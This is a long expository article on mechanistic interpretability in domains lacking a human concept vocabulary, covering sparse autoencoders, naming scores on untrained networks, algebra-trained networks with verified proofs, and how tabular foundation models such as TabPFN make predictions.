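# Interpretability in domains without a human concept vocabulary: tables, scientific models and lending

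## How mechanistic interpretability works and where human concepts enter it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that use numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. Engineers can read every weight and intermediate result exactly and still not know why the network gives its answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of a body but not yet understanding the body.

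Under one fairly strict definition, an explanation is mechanistic if it concerns the network itself rather than the software around it, refers to parts that really exist, follows the causes step by step to the output, and could turn out to be false. This excludes more familiar explainable AI methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input pushed a given output up or down without examining the steps in between.

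Nearly all mechanistic interpretability research has studied networks for images and text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review of the field, traces the vast majority of it to three model families: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. Anyone can look at the pictures that most strongly activate part of an image network and say "curves" or "dogs". For images and text, people share a concept vocabulary, a set of familiar, named ideas that they can recognise in examples. They can recognise much less in a table of loan applications, a list of gene activities in a cell or a simulated flow of air. Whether the method still works on such data depends on which of its steps use the vocabulary.

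### The basic methods

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of *d* numbers called activations, written *h*. Early researchers studied these numbers one at a time, as readings from single artificial neurons. In image models, some neurons responded to one recognisable thing, such as a vertical edge, but many others respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually analyse features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (or, in the simple case, a single neuron) that they take to stand for one thing. In a language model, for example, a feature might grow stronger the more positive the sentiment of a passage. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reasonably object that the literature also uses "feature" for the property of the input, in this case the sentiment itself. Statisticians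 also call a column of a table a feature, so it is safer to call the column an input variable and keep "feature" for the direction inside the network.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. This works as long as few features are active at once. A language model can use a direction for "serendipitous" that overlaps slightly with many others, because the idea seldom comes up. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as unproven in large language models. Neurons that respond to several different features fit the hypothesis, but they can also arise in networks with enough dimensions for every feature.

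A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Linguists have used probes to test whether a given layer of a text model contains information such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder removes the need to choose the quantity in advance. This auxiliary network rewrites *h* as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns *h* into a list *z* of feature strengths, usually several times longer than *h* itself, and a decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction *ĥ*. Training minimises

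$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

where the average runs over activations from a large body of data. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, with λ setting their weight, and so drives most of them to zero. A plain count of active features would express the aim better, but the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere, which leaves the training procedure nothing to follow. There is also a loophole: the autoencoder could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to compensate. Researchers close it by fixing the length of each direction at one. The stock example from language is a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

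Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause a network's output. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and checks how the output changes. Suppose the researcher patches activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry the difference between the two countries. The test cannot detect what both runs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Ablation is a cruder version in which the researcher deletes the activations instead of replacing them.

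### From activations to a claim

A researcher who suspects that a language model has a feature for the colour blue can apply the standard that Barez and colleagues set for a single neuron, also using blue as their example. The feature should be strongly active on the word "blue" and almost inactive elsewhere, and turning its activity up or down should shift the output towards or away from blue.

Human concepts enter before anyone looks at an activation. To train a probe, the researcher must label texts as blue or not blue, so a probe can only find what somebody already thought to look for. Studies of circuits (groups of parts that together produce one behaviour) also begin with a task that a person has defined. *Open Problems* treats this as a weakness and cites evidence that a circuit can match a network well on average over such a task but badly on single examples. The network may not process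 everything that a person groups into one task in the same way.

A sparse autoencoder does not need names for the features it finds. Its loss function is computed only from the network's activations, so it would run just as well on a network trained on seismic data. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone who uses one assumes in advance that features are sparse and add up linearly. If the network stores a quantity in another form, the autoencoder may miss it or split it into pieces.

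Researchers then name each feature, usually by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and looking for what they share. This step relies most openly on human concepts, and its failures are well documented. Human annotators have given very different meanings to the same direction in BERT, depending on which collection of text the examples came from. People also find plausible meanings for directions that researchers picked arbitrarily. A person who expects human concepts will tend to find them, even where the network uses something unfamiliar.

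A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features or more, so language models now do most of the naming and scoring. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes one common test. After a feature has been named from its top examples, a language model reads the name and a set of passages with marked words. The model's task is to separate the passages whose marked words activated the feature from those whose marked words did not. The score is an AUC, the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Because the model learned its concepts from human writing, a feature with no ready description will score badly whether it is noise or a real quantity that nobody has named. Scoring is probably the step that a missing vocabulary harms most.

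Researchers can use patching and ablation to find important components of a model without naming what those components represent. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports such a search in TabPFN-2.5, a network that makes predictions from tables. On two synthetic datasets, removing one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) changed the network's numerical output far more than removing any of the others.

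The last step is to judge whether the explanation is complete. Researchers can partly measure this by checking that the proposed circuit behaves like the whole network, that every part of it contributes and that nothing outside it matters. Explanations often leave a lot out. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, performance fell to that of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Someone must still decide whether the unexplained remainder is important, which requires some idea of what else the network might be doing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds that the field has no unified method of evaluation, so results depend on human interpretation and researchers can explain one circuit in several ways.

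### Plausible names for untrained networks

A high naming score should mean that a name fits something the network learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by comparing trained language models with versions that were wholly or mostly untrained. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made three comparisons for each trained model. The first had every weight redrawn at random, with the mean and spread of the originals preserved. The second kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) on entry, and randomised the rest. The third was the model before its first training step. As a baseline for the lowest scores, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token, so that its activations could not track the text. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these, sampled 100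 features from each autoencoder, and used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write and test the names.

The version given noise scored near chance, as expected. The untrained networks scored close to the trained ones, and their curves overlap in the largest model. Training still made a visible difference in the smallest model, which agrees with earlier results on single-layer networks.

Features of untrained networks can have fitting names, probably because the names describe the text rather than anything the network has learned. These features tend to respond to one token or a handful of them, and "the word *short*" is a correct name for a feature that responds to "short". Language is already sparse, and random weights do not destroy that structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions, *x = Dz* with most of *z* at zero, then multiplying by any matrix *W* gives *Wx = (WD)z*,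 which has new directions but the same sparse strengths. Experiments on toy data suggest that random layers may even increase the sparsity, though Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in real models.

The trained networks did differ from the untrained ones in one respect. In deeper layers, their features responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract ideas, while the untrained networks' features stayed tied to particular words. The average naming score did not reflect this difference, so a name can fit a feature well and still give no information about what training put there. Heap and colleagues ask for an untrained network as a routine control, and there seems to be no good reason to leave it out. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models.

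The result may not hold outside language. A similar comparison on chess found that sparse autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because rare words correspond to meanings, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare on the board. A naming score from a new domain therefore means little until someone has compared trained and random networks in that domain.

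### What "no vocabulary" can mean

People speak of domains without a vocabulary when they have rather different problems in mind.

In lending, a model's inputs and output have names. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that the columns of a table already are concepts (age, income, blood pressure), while in other kinds of data someone has to extract them. But a direction halfway through a credit model may combine income, length of employment and recent card use in proportions that loan officers have no word for. A researcher can still list those inputs and patch the direction to see what it does. Lenders can also work around the missing vocabulary by imposing structural constraints on the model from the start, such as a rule that higher income never raises the predicted risk.

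Cell and molecular biology have a partial vocabulary of human concepts. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from words, and sparse autoencoders trained on one of them, ESM-2, have found features that match established concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls this result promising but warns that interpretability explains the model rather than the world. This warning matters most for features that match no known concept, which might reflect undiscovered biology, a quirk of the training data or noise. A feature's top examples alone can't show which of these it is, and a claim about biology needs evidence from outside the network.

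Chess has an old and rich vocabulary, but the best programs play better than the people who developed it. "Fork" or "pin" may loosely fit a feature while the network tracks something finer. Some researchers have tried to teach these finer concepts to grandmasters, and others propose coining new words for them.

Mathematics gives researchers some vocabulary in all of these domains, because concepts such as frequency, average and distance belong to no particular subject. The best-known case is a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a Fourier transform, representing numbers as waves of certain frequencies, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes networks for tables in similarly mathematical terms. One model behaves as if it took a weighted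 vote among similar rows, and another as if it compared each new row with the average of each class. These findings come from probes and interventions on 49 datasets, and the subject matter of the tables played no part. A lender could learn from such a description how the network uses past borrowers, but not why two borrowers count as similar, which a refused applicant would want to know.

### Explanatory optimism and its critics

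Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, meaning networks that perform well on data they have not seen. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to such a network's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. A machine will use some concepts that people don't have, but people could learn many of these with effort, good explanations and the help of tools. Any that nobody could ever grasp are "alien concepts".

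Both forms of the principle apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They model the idea on the theory of computation, where any universal computer can simulate any other. They acknowledge that they offer no argument that the principle is true, but they claim that if even the weak form is false, mechanistic interpretability faces limits that no better technique will remove. The principle could hold even if people have almost no vocabulary for these systems today, since it concerns what people could come to understand.

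Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, expressed a similar hope in a comment on a post by evhub (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, Olah speculated that it must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped that people could understand them with enough effort. The post included a diagram of how readable networks become as they grow stronger. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* describes that diagram as a vague intuition that seems to have been about image networks in particular. Daniel Filan objected in a later comment that image classifiers were weak evidence for such a general claim. Filan added that a concept may be easy to understand but hard to recover from a network's connections, just as neuroscientists find it hard to recover human concepts from the brain. Filan also didn't know of anyone who had learned something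 new about Go by studying the inside of a Go program.

The opposing view is that interpretability has succeeded mostly because it was applied to domains people could already read. The concentration on images and text fits this view, as does the remark by Barez and colleagues that concepts which matter to a network but match no human category remain "underexplored". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) predicts difficulty with time series because the tokens "lack discrete human semantics", and says researchers will need new dictionary methods for continuous signals.

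*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed responses from 377 people, who had to predict where a vision model's feature would respond in a new image and describe what the feature stood for. Across six models, the readability of features did not correlate with performance on any benchmark tested. Features tended to be more readable when they responded to a compact area of the image and when the model's broad categories resembled human ones. A sceptic would have predicted the link with human-like categories, but a correlation across six models is weak evidence.

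The sceptical view is a claim about which cases researchers happened to choose, so a good case from elsewhere could refute it. The network for modular addition is an ambiguous candidate. Its method surprised the people who found it, but it uses Fourier analysis, which mathematicians had known for two centuries. An optimist can count the result as a discovery about an unfamiliar mechanism, and a sceptic can answer that the researchers recognised mathematics they already knew.

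## Networks trained on algebra: two explanations of the same model

People have no everyday words for what happens inside a network that does algebra, but they can describe the task mathematically. Researchers can list every possible input, work out every right answer and draw on a large body of theory about the structure that connects them. If a good vocabulary were enough to settle how a network works, it should be enough for these networks.

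### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 112 + 1 is 0, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. It got the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

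The trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is a frequency. Its middle layers combine the two inputs with school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last step gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

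For example, to add 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 becomes 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The number 5 becomes 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The formulas give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the angle 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 both score 0.87, so the right answer leads by only 0.13. Adding a second wave with *k* = 5, where each hour is 150 degrees, brings the right answer's total to 2, while no wrong answer gets more than 1. The network used five waves for its 113 numbers, where a single wave would leave a lead of less than 0.002.

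Nanda and colleagues found this by noticing that the activations rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. A Fourier transform then showed that only a few frequencies mattered. When they kept only the waves at the five frequencies in the output scores, the loss (the error that training minimises) fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry those waves from the hidden layer to the output, the network did worse than guessing.

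A network can also look uninterpretable because researchers analyze it with unsuitable mathematics. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier, less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain. The network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1.

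Even networks trained on addition do not always learn the clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms.

### Groups, cosets and representations

Researchers began to disagree seriously when they moved from addition to groups in general. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, called S₅. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

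A subgroup is a group inside a larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave the card in place 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same element of the larger group gives a coset. One coset of this subgroup contains all the rearrangements that move the card in place 5 to place 1, another those that move it to place 2, and so on. The five cosets have 24 members each and together cover the whole group.

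A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. S₅ has seven irreducible representations. One, the sign representation, assigns +1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Another, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency.

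### One network, two algorithms

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine elements of S₅ and concluded that the networks used a general form of the clock algorithm. On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*) that represent the inputs *x* and *y*, multiplies them to get ρ(*xy*), and scores each candidate answer *z* by the trace of ρ(*xyz*⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on that matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest for the identity, and *xyz*⁻¹ is the identity exactly when *z* = *xy*. If the matrices are rotations, the score is twice the cosine from the clock.

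In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, only the sign and standard representations mattered. The traces from these two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores for all 120 answers. Removing the part of the hidden layer that carried ρ(*xy*) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They found the same algorithm in two types of network trained on seven groups, although networks with different random starting weights often ended up with different representations.

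Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reproduced the set-up for S₅ and S₆, the rearrangements of six cards. They found that the signal each input sent to a neuron was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. More than 99% of neurons showed at least some of this pattern. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the simple case of multiplying +1s and −1s.

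In one of their examples, a neuron helps to test whether two rearrangements together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first moves that card to some place *j*, and the second moves the card in some place *i* to place 1, so the test succeeds exactly when *i* = *j*. The neuron adds 2*j* − 6 from the first rearrangement to 6 − 2*i* from the second, and the sum is zero only when *i* = *j*. Like the others in this network, the neuron follows the ReLU rule, outputting the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A partner neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output when the sum is negative. If either neuron's output is positive, the network can rule out every answer that moves the card in place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify any rearrangement by elimination.

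Stander and colleagues supported this explanation with interventions on 128 networks. Swapping the weights for the two inputs cut average accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's signal cut it to zero, while reversing both did not reduce accuracy, as expected from the cancelling mechanism. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that a single neuron could detect both kinds of mismatch, greatly reduced the loss. They argued that the matrix multiplication explanation gave no reason to expect this improvement.

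Much of the evidence fits both accounts because they predict nearly the same outputs. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(*xyz*⁻¹) is the number of cards that *xy* and *z* move to the same place, minus one. A network that multiplied matrices and one that counted matching cards could therefore rank the answers identically. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces, and use it to explain away the 2023 result.

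### The structure both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. For the standard representation of S₅, the weights come from five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The matrices only shuffle these points among themselves, and Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. Networks for two smaller groups use three-dimensional ρ-sets, which are easy to plot. The points recovered from their weights form a tetrahedron and an icosahedron.

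In a complete circuit there is a neuron, or a small cluster of them, for each ordered pair of points *p* and *q*. Added together, the neurons give answer *z* the score

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{p,q} p^\top \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,q\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[v^\top(p-q)\right]$$

where *v* is a vector that all the neurons share. For the right answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity and drops out. Pairs with *p* = *q* contribute nothing because the ReLU term is zero. Any two different points have a negative product, so with the minus sign in front they can only raise the score. A wrong answer moves some points onto others, which makes the products for those pairs positive and lowers the score.

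The formula depends on the inputs only through *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, so a network that followed it exactly would treat all 14,400 pairs of inputs alike. This symmetry is called bi-equivariance.

Both earlier accounts were partly right. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one input fits the ρ-set description if and only if it is built from a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. Unlike the earlier accounts, the new one explains how the neurons work together. It also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same dimension, a puzzle from 2023 because the two seemed equally complex. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five points and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten points and needs 100 of the network's 128 neurons.

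Theory also gives some support for describing these networks in terms of representations. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analysed a simplified two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs. During one stage of training, each neuron independently increases the value of a mathematical function, and every local maximum of that function lies in a single irreducible representation or a matched pair of them. This suggests that the representations arise from training and are not just a pattern mathematicians like to see.

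The earlier interventions were weaker evidence for the coset account than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so the coset account cannot be right for these networks. The results were still the same. Swapping the inputs' weights or reversing one sign destroyed accuracy, reversing both signs did not, and taking the absolute value reduced the loss.

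### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already proposed a stricter test, which judges an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy or tightens the guarantee. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less work.

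The experiments used 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Checking every input takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the true average accuracy, 99.92%. A proof that treats the network's main pathways separately takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. A proof that uses more of the explanation takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%, because the explanation does not fit the network perfectly.

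Wu and colleagues applied the method to the group networks. They wrote a verifier, a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights and a proposed interpretation. It first builds an idealised model that follows the interpretation exactly. It then calculates the margin by which this model's score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. Because of bi-equivariance, a single run gives the margin for every input. Finally, the verifier compares the two models' weights to bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.

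Suppose the idealised model scores the right answer 10 points above the closest wrong answer, a margin of 10. If the real network's score for the right answer is at most 3 lower than in the idealised model, and its scores for wrong answers are at most 4 higher, the right answer still wins by at least 3. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs where the margin is larger than these two differences combined. The guarantee remains valid even if the interpretation is false, but it falls towards zero because the idealised model is too far from the real network or answers badly itself.

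On 100 networks trained on S₅, the ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The verifier's time does not include finding the interpretation, which involved a fragile clustering step. Wu and colleagues ran this step several times for each network and kept the best result, which is harmless here because every guarantee is valid.

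Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy bound from either earlier explanation alone. The verifier for the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The 2023 account did no better, because it treated the ReLU step as a black box and so left out how the network multiplies.

The researchers' own explanation failed on roughly half the networks, and the guarantee for these was also zero. Many of them departed from the formula because the vector *v* varied between neurons or some pairs of points were missing. All these networks still fitted both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so without the proofs the researchers might well have believed that they understood every network.

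Group theory gave researchers precise terms, which let them state the rival accounts exactly and later prove how the two were related. But cosets and representations were both familiar ideas that matched the activations, and each team found one and stopped too early. The better explanation needed a new term, although Wu and colleagues built it from textbook concepts. That gives some support to the optimistic view that people can learn the concepts they lack.

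*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. The score does not depend on whether the explanation sounds plausible, though people still have to think of the explanation and turn it into a program. Wu and colleagues wrote the coset verifier themselves and accept that it may have been more pessimistic than necessary, so its guarantees of zero do not refute the coset account. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good proof.

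### Why the proofs have stayed small

One obstacle is labour, since researchers have had to write a proof by hand for each kind of model and task. Another is noise. Every part of a network does a little that the explanation leaves out, and a proof has to assume that these leftovers combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues call them "compounding structureless errors". If ε is the error bound at one layer, the bound at the next is

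$$\varepsilon_{l} = K_{l}\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_{l}$$

where *K* is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and δ is the new error it adds. If each layer could double a difference, twenty layers would multiply the first error by about a million, even if the leftovers mostly cancelled in practice.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reduces the labour by giving a general recipe for turning a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, into a proof. Noise remains a problem. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gives meaningful bounds within a single layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. A training penalty doubled the strongest feature's share of the input to a neuron, from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction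 quality, so there is room to improve the bounds.

Other work from 2026 proves narrower results about larger models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from a model's real activations when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They compute the bound one layer at a time, for GPT-2 and other open models. Special training cut the bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to synonyms, and changing one word to a synonym altered its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

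Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that statements about attention hold for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with provable guarantees but relies on verification software that cannot yet handle the most advanced models. These advances cover only small neighbourhoods of inputs or single components, and neither proves that a large model performs its task correctly. Barez and colleagues still see a clear gap between mechanistic explanations and safety guarantees.

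A larger proof of accuracy would also require the right answer for every input it covers. For a group, the multiplication table gives all of these answers. No such table exists for cells or borrowers, so a proof about a credit model's accuracy could cover only past applicants whose outcomes are on record. The structural constraints that lenders impose guarantee something narrower than accuracy, but they don't require knowing the right answers.

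## What mechanistic interpretability has found in networks for tables

The networks trained on algebra each learned one task with a fixed rule. A network for tables may receive loan records and then hospital records, and must infer a new rule for each. Researchers have learned a good deal about how these networks infer the rules, but have found few internal parts that a loan officer or a doctor would recognise.

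### How a network reads a table

A table has a row for each case and a column for each input variable. Neighbouring columns may be unrelated, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph, which usually belong to the same object, and swapping columns leaves the information unchanged. Some columns hold numbers, such as income, and others hold categories, such as occupation. Most importantly, the meaning of a column changes from table to table, so a 0.7 in the third column could be a debt ratio in one table and a blood test result in the next.

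A tabular foundation model is a network that developers train once on many tables, often synthetic ones, and then use on new tables without changing its weights. The user supplies labelled rows, such as past borrowers and whether they defaulted, along with a new, unlabelled row. The network predicts the missing label in a single pass. This is called in-context learning, and language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

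*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) describes how TabPFN v2, a widely used model of this kind, makes a prediction. The model converts categories to numbers, rescales the columns and turns each cell into a token, adding a small perturbation to distinguish the columns. The new row gets a placeholder in place of its label. Each layer then applies two kinds of attention, in which a token draws on others in proportion to a set of weights. One kind moves information between rows and the other between columns. After the last layer, the network turns the placeholder's activations into a prediction.

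Training on synthetic tables limits the facts such a network can learn. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) point out in *Is One Layer Enough?* that a language model can memorise the link between Paris and France because its training text contains it. TabPFN is trained on artificial numbers, which contain no facts about mortgages or heart attacks, so any information it uses about borrowers has to come from the rows in the current table.

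Biloš and colleagues found that shuffling a table's columns could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, even though column order should make no difference. Setting one group of weights in TabPFNv2 to zero removed nearly all of this sensitivity without lowering accuracy.

### A weighted vote and a comparison of averages

Biloš and colleagues derived their two rules (the weighted vote and the comparison with class averages) from three model families: TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. The three families have almost the same average accuracy on the 49 datasets, which might suggest that they work in the same way.

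The vote matches TabPFNv2's behaviour. At layer 9, its attention gives each labelled row a weight *w*, and the weights add up to one. If *y* is 1 for a past borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, the predicted probability of default is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\,y_i$$

If three past borrowers have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third defaulted, the vote gives a 70% probability of default.

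The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the network's. The correlation was higher with two classes (0.93) than with ten (0.80), where processing after the vote seems to contribute more. To test whether the network needs the vote's weights, the researchers made them all equal. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always guessing the most common class.

TabICLv2 compresses each row into a single list of numbers early on and never focuses sharply on particular rows. Its predictions fit a rule that averages the final activations of the labelled rows in each class and assigns the new row to the class with the nearest average. This rule works for classification, but the researchers found no simple rule for the version that predicts quantities.

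They also applied each rule to the other networks' activations, with these average accuracies:

| Network | Full network | Weighted vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

Swapping the rules between TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 causes a drop of 33 points in one direction and 40 in the other. Networks with nearly equal scores can evidently use the same labelled rows in very different ways.

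Biloš and colleagues caution that these rules "are not claims about internal computation" but simple descriptions of behaviour that could turn out to be false. The explanations of the group networks go further, accounting for individual neurons. Still, the vote is more than a description of behaviour, because its weights come from inside the network and equalising them ruins the predictions. It does not explain how the earlier layers set the weights. Distances between the rows' activations at layer 8 account for only about half of the variation in the weights.

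The vote missed the researchers' standard for a faithful stand-in on 9 of the 49 datasets, and the class-average rule missed it on 6. The standard includes an accuracy within 3 points of the network's. Since the vote trails TabPFNv2 by 5 points on average, it probably does very badly on a few of the 9 datasets.

A good rule should predict a network's mistakes as well as its successes. If TabPFNv2 takes a vote, flipping the labels of rows that lie close to many others should hurt it unusually badly. If TabICLv2 compares distances to averages, replacing each value with its rank in the column should hurt it, because ranks preserve order but distort distance. Both attacks hurt these networks more than they hurt a small neural network trained from scratch on the altered data. But the attacks did not clearly separate the two networks. Flipping labels lowered TabPFNv2's score by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's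 by 3.3, while using ranks lowered them by 8.0 and 10.1, with widely overlapping margins of error. The results therefore support the general idea that both networks compare rows by similarity, but the swaps are much better evidence that one votes and the other uses averages.

Researchers have also reached different conclusions about how early an answer forms in the network. Biloš and colleagues trained probes on TabPFNv2's labelled rows and tested them on new rows. Accuracy was 0.47 at layer 8 and 0.78 at layer 9. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of six models and got good predictions from early layers in all of them. The difference may come from the probes. Labelled rows already contain their answers, so the network may represent them differently from new rows until the later layers, and a probe trained on one kind of row would fail on the other before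 that point.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues then built a network that runs a single layer repeatedly. It performed about as well as a six-layer network with five times as many parameters. Much of what these models do may be gradual refinement. If so, an explanation that gives every layer its own job would overstate how much the layers differ.

### What makes two rows similar

A vote among similar rows depends on measuring similarity by the columns that matter for the prediction, since two borrowers can match on thirty irrelevant columns and differ on a relevant one.

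Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this by adding up to seven useless columns to tables for each original column. They measured the effect with R², the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for. On 42 real datasets, the median drop in R² was 0.0014 for TabPFN v2 and 0.0713 for TabDPT, a model that represents each row as a single token.

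These two models also differ in their training data. To isolate the effect of design, the researchers trained small networks of both types on identical artificial tasks, where the target was a weighted sum of some of the columns plus noise. In these tasks, the best estimate of column *j*'s coefficient has an exact formula:

$$\hat{\beta}_j = \lambda\,q_j\,c_j$$

Here *c* measures how closely the column varies with the target in the labelled rows, and λ shrinks the estimate to allow for noise. The factor *q* is the probability, given the labelled rows, that the column matters. The network can treat all columns alike if every column matters, because every *q* is then 1. If only a few matter, it has to compute a separate *q* for each column in each new table.

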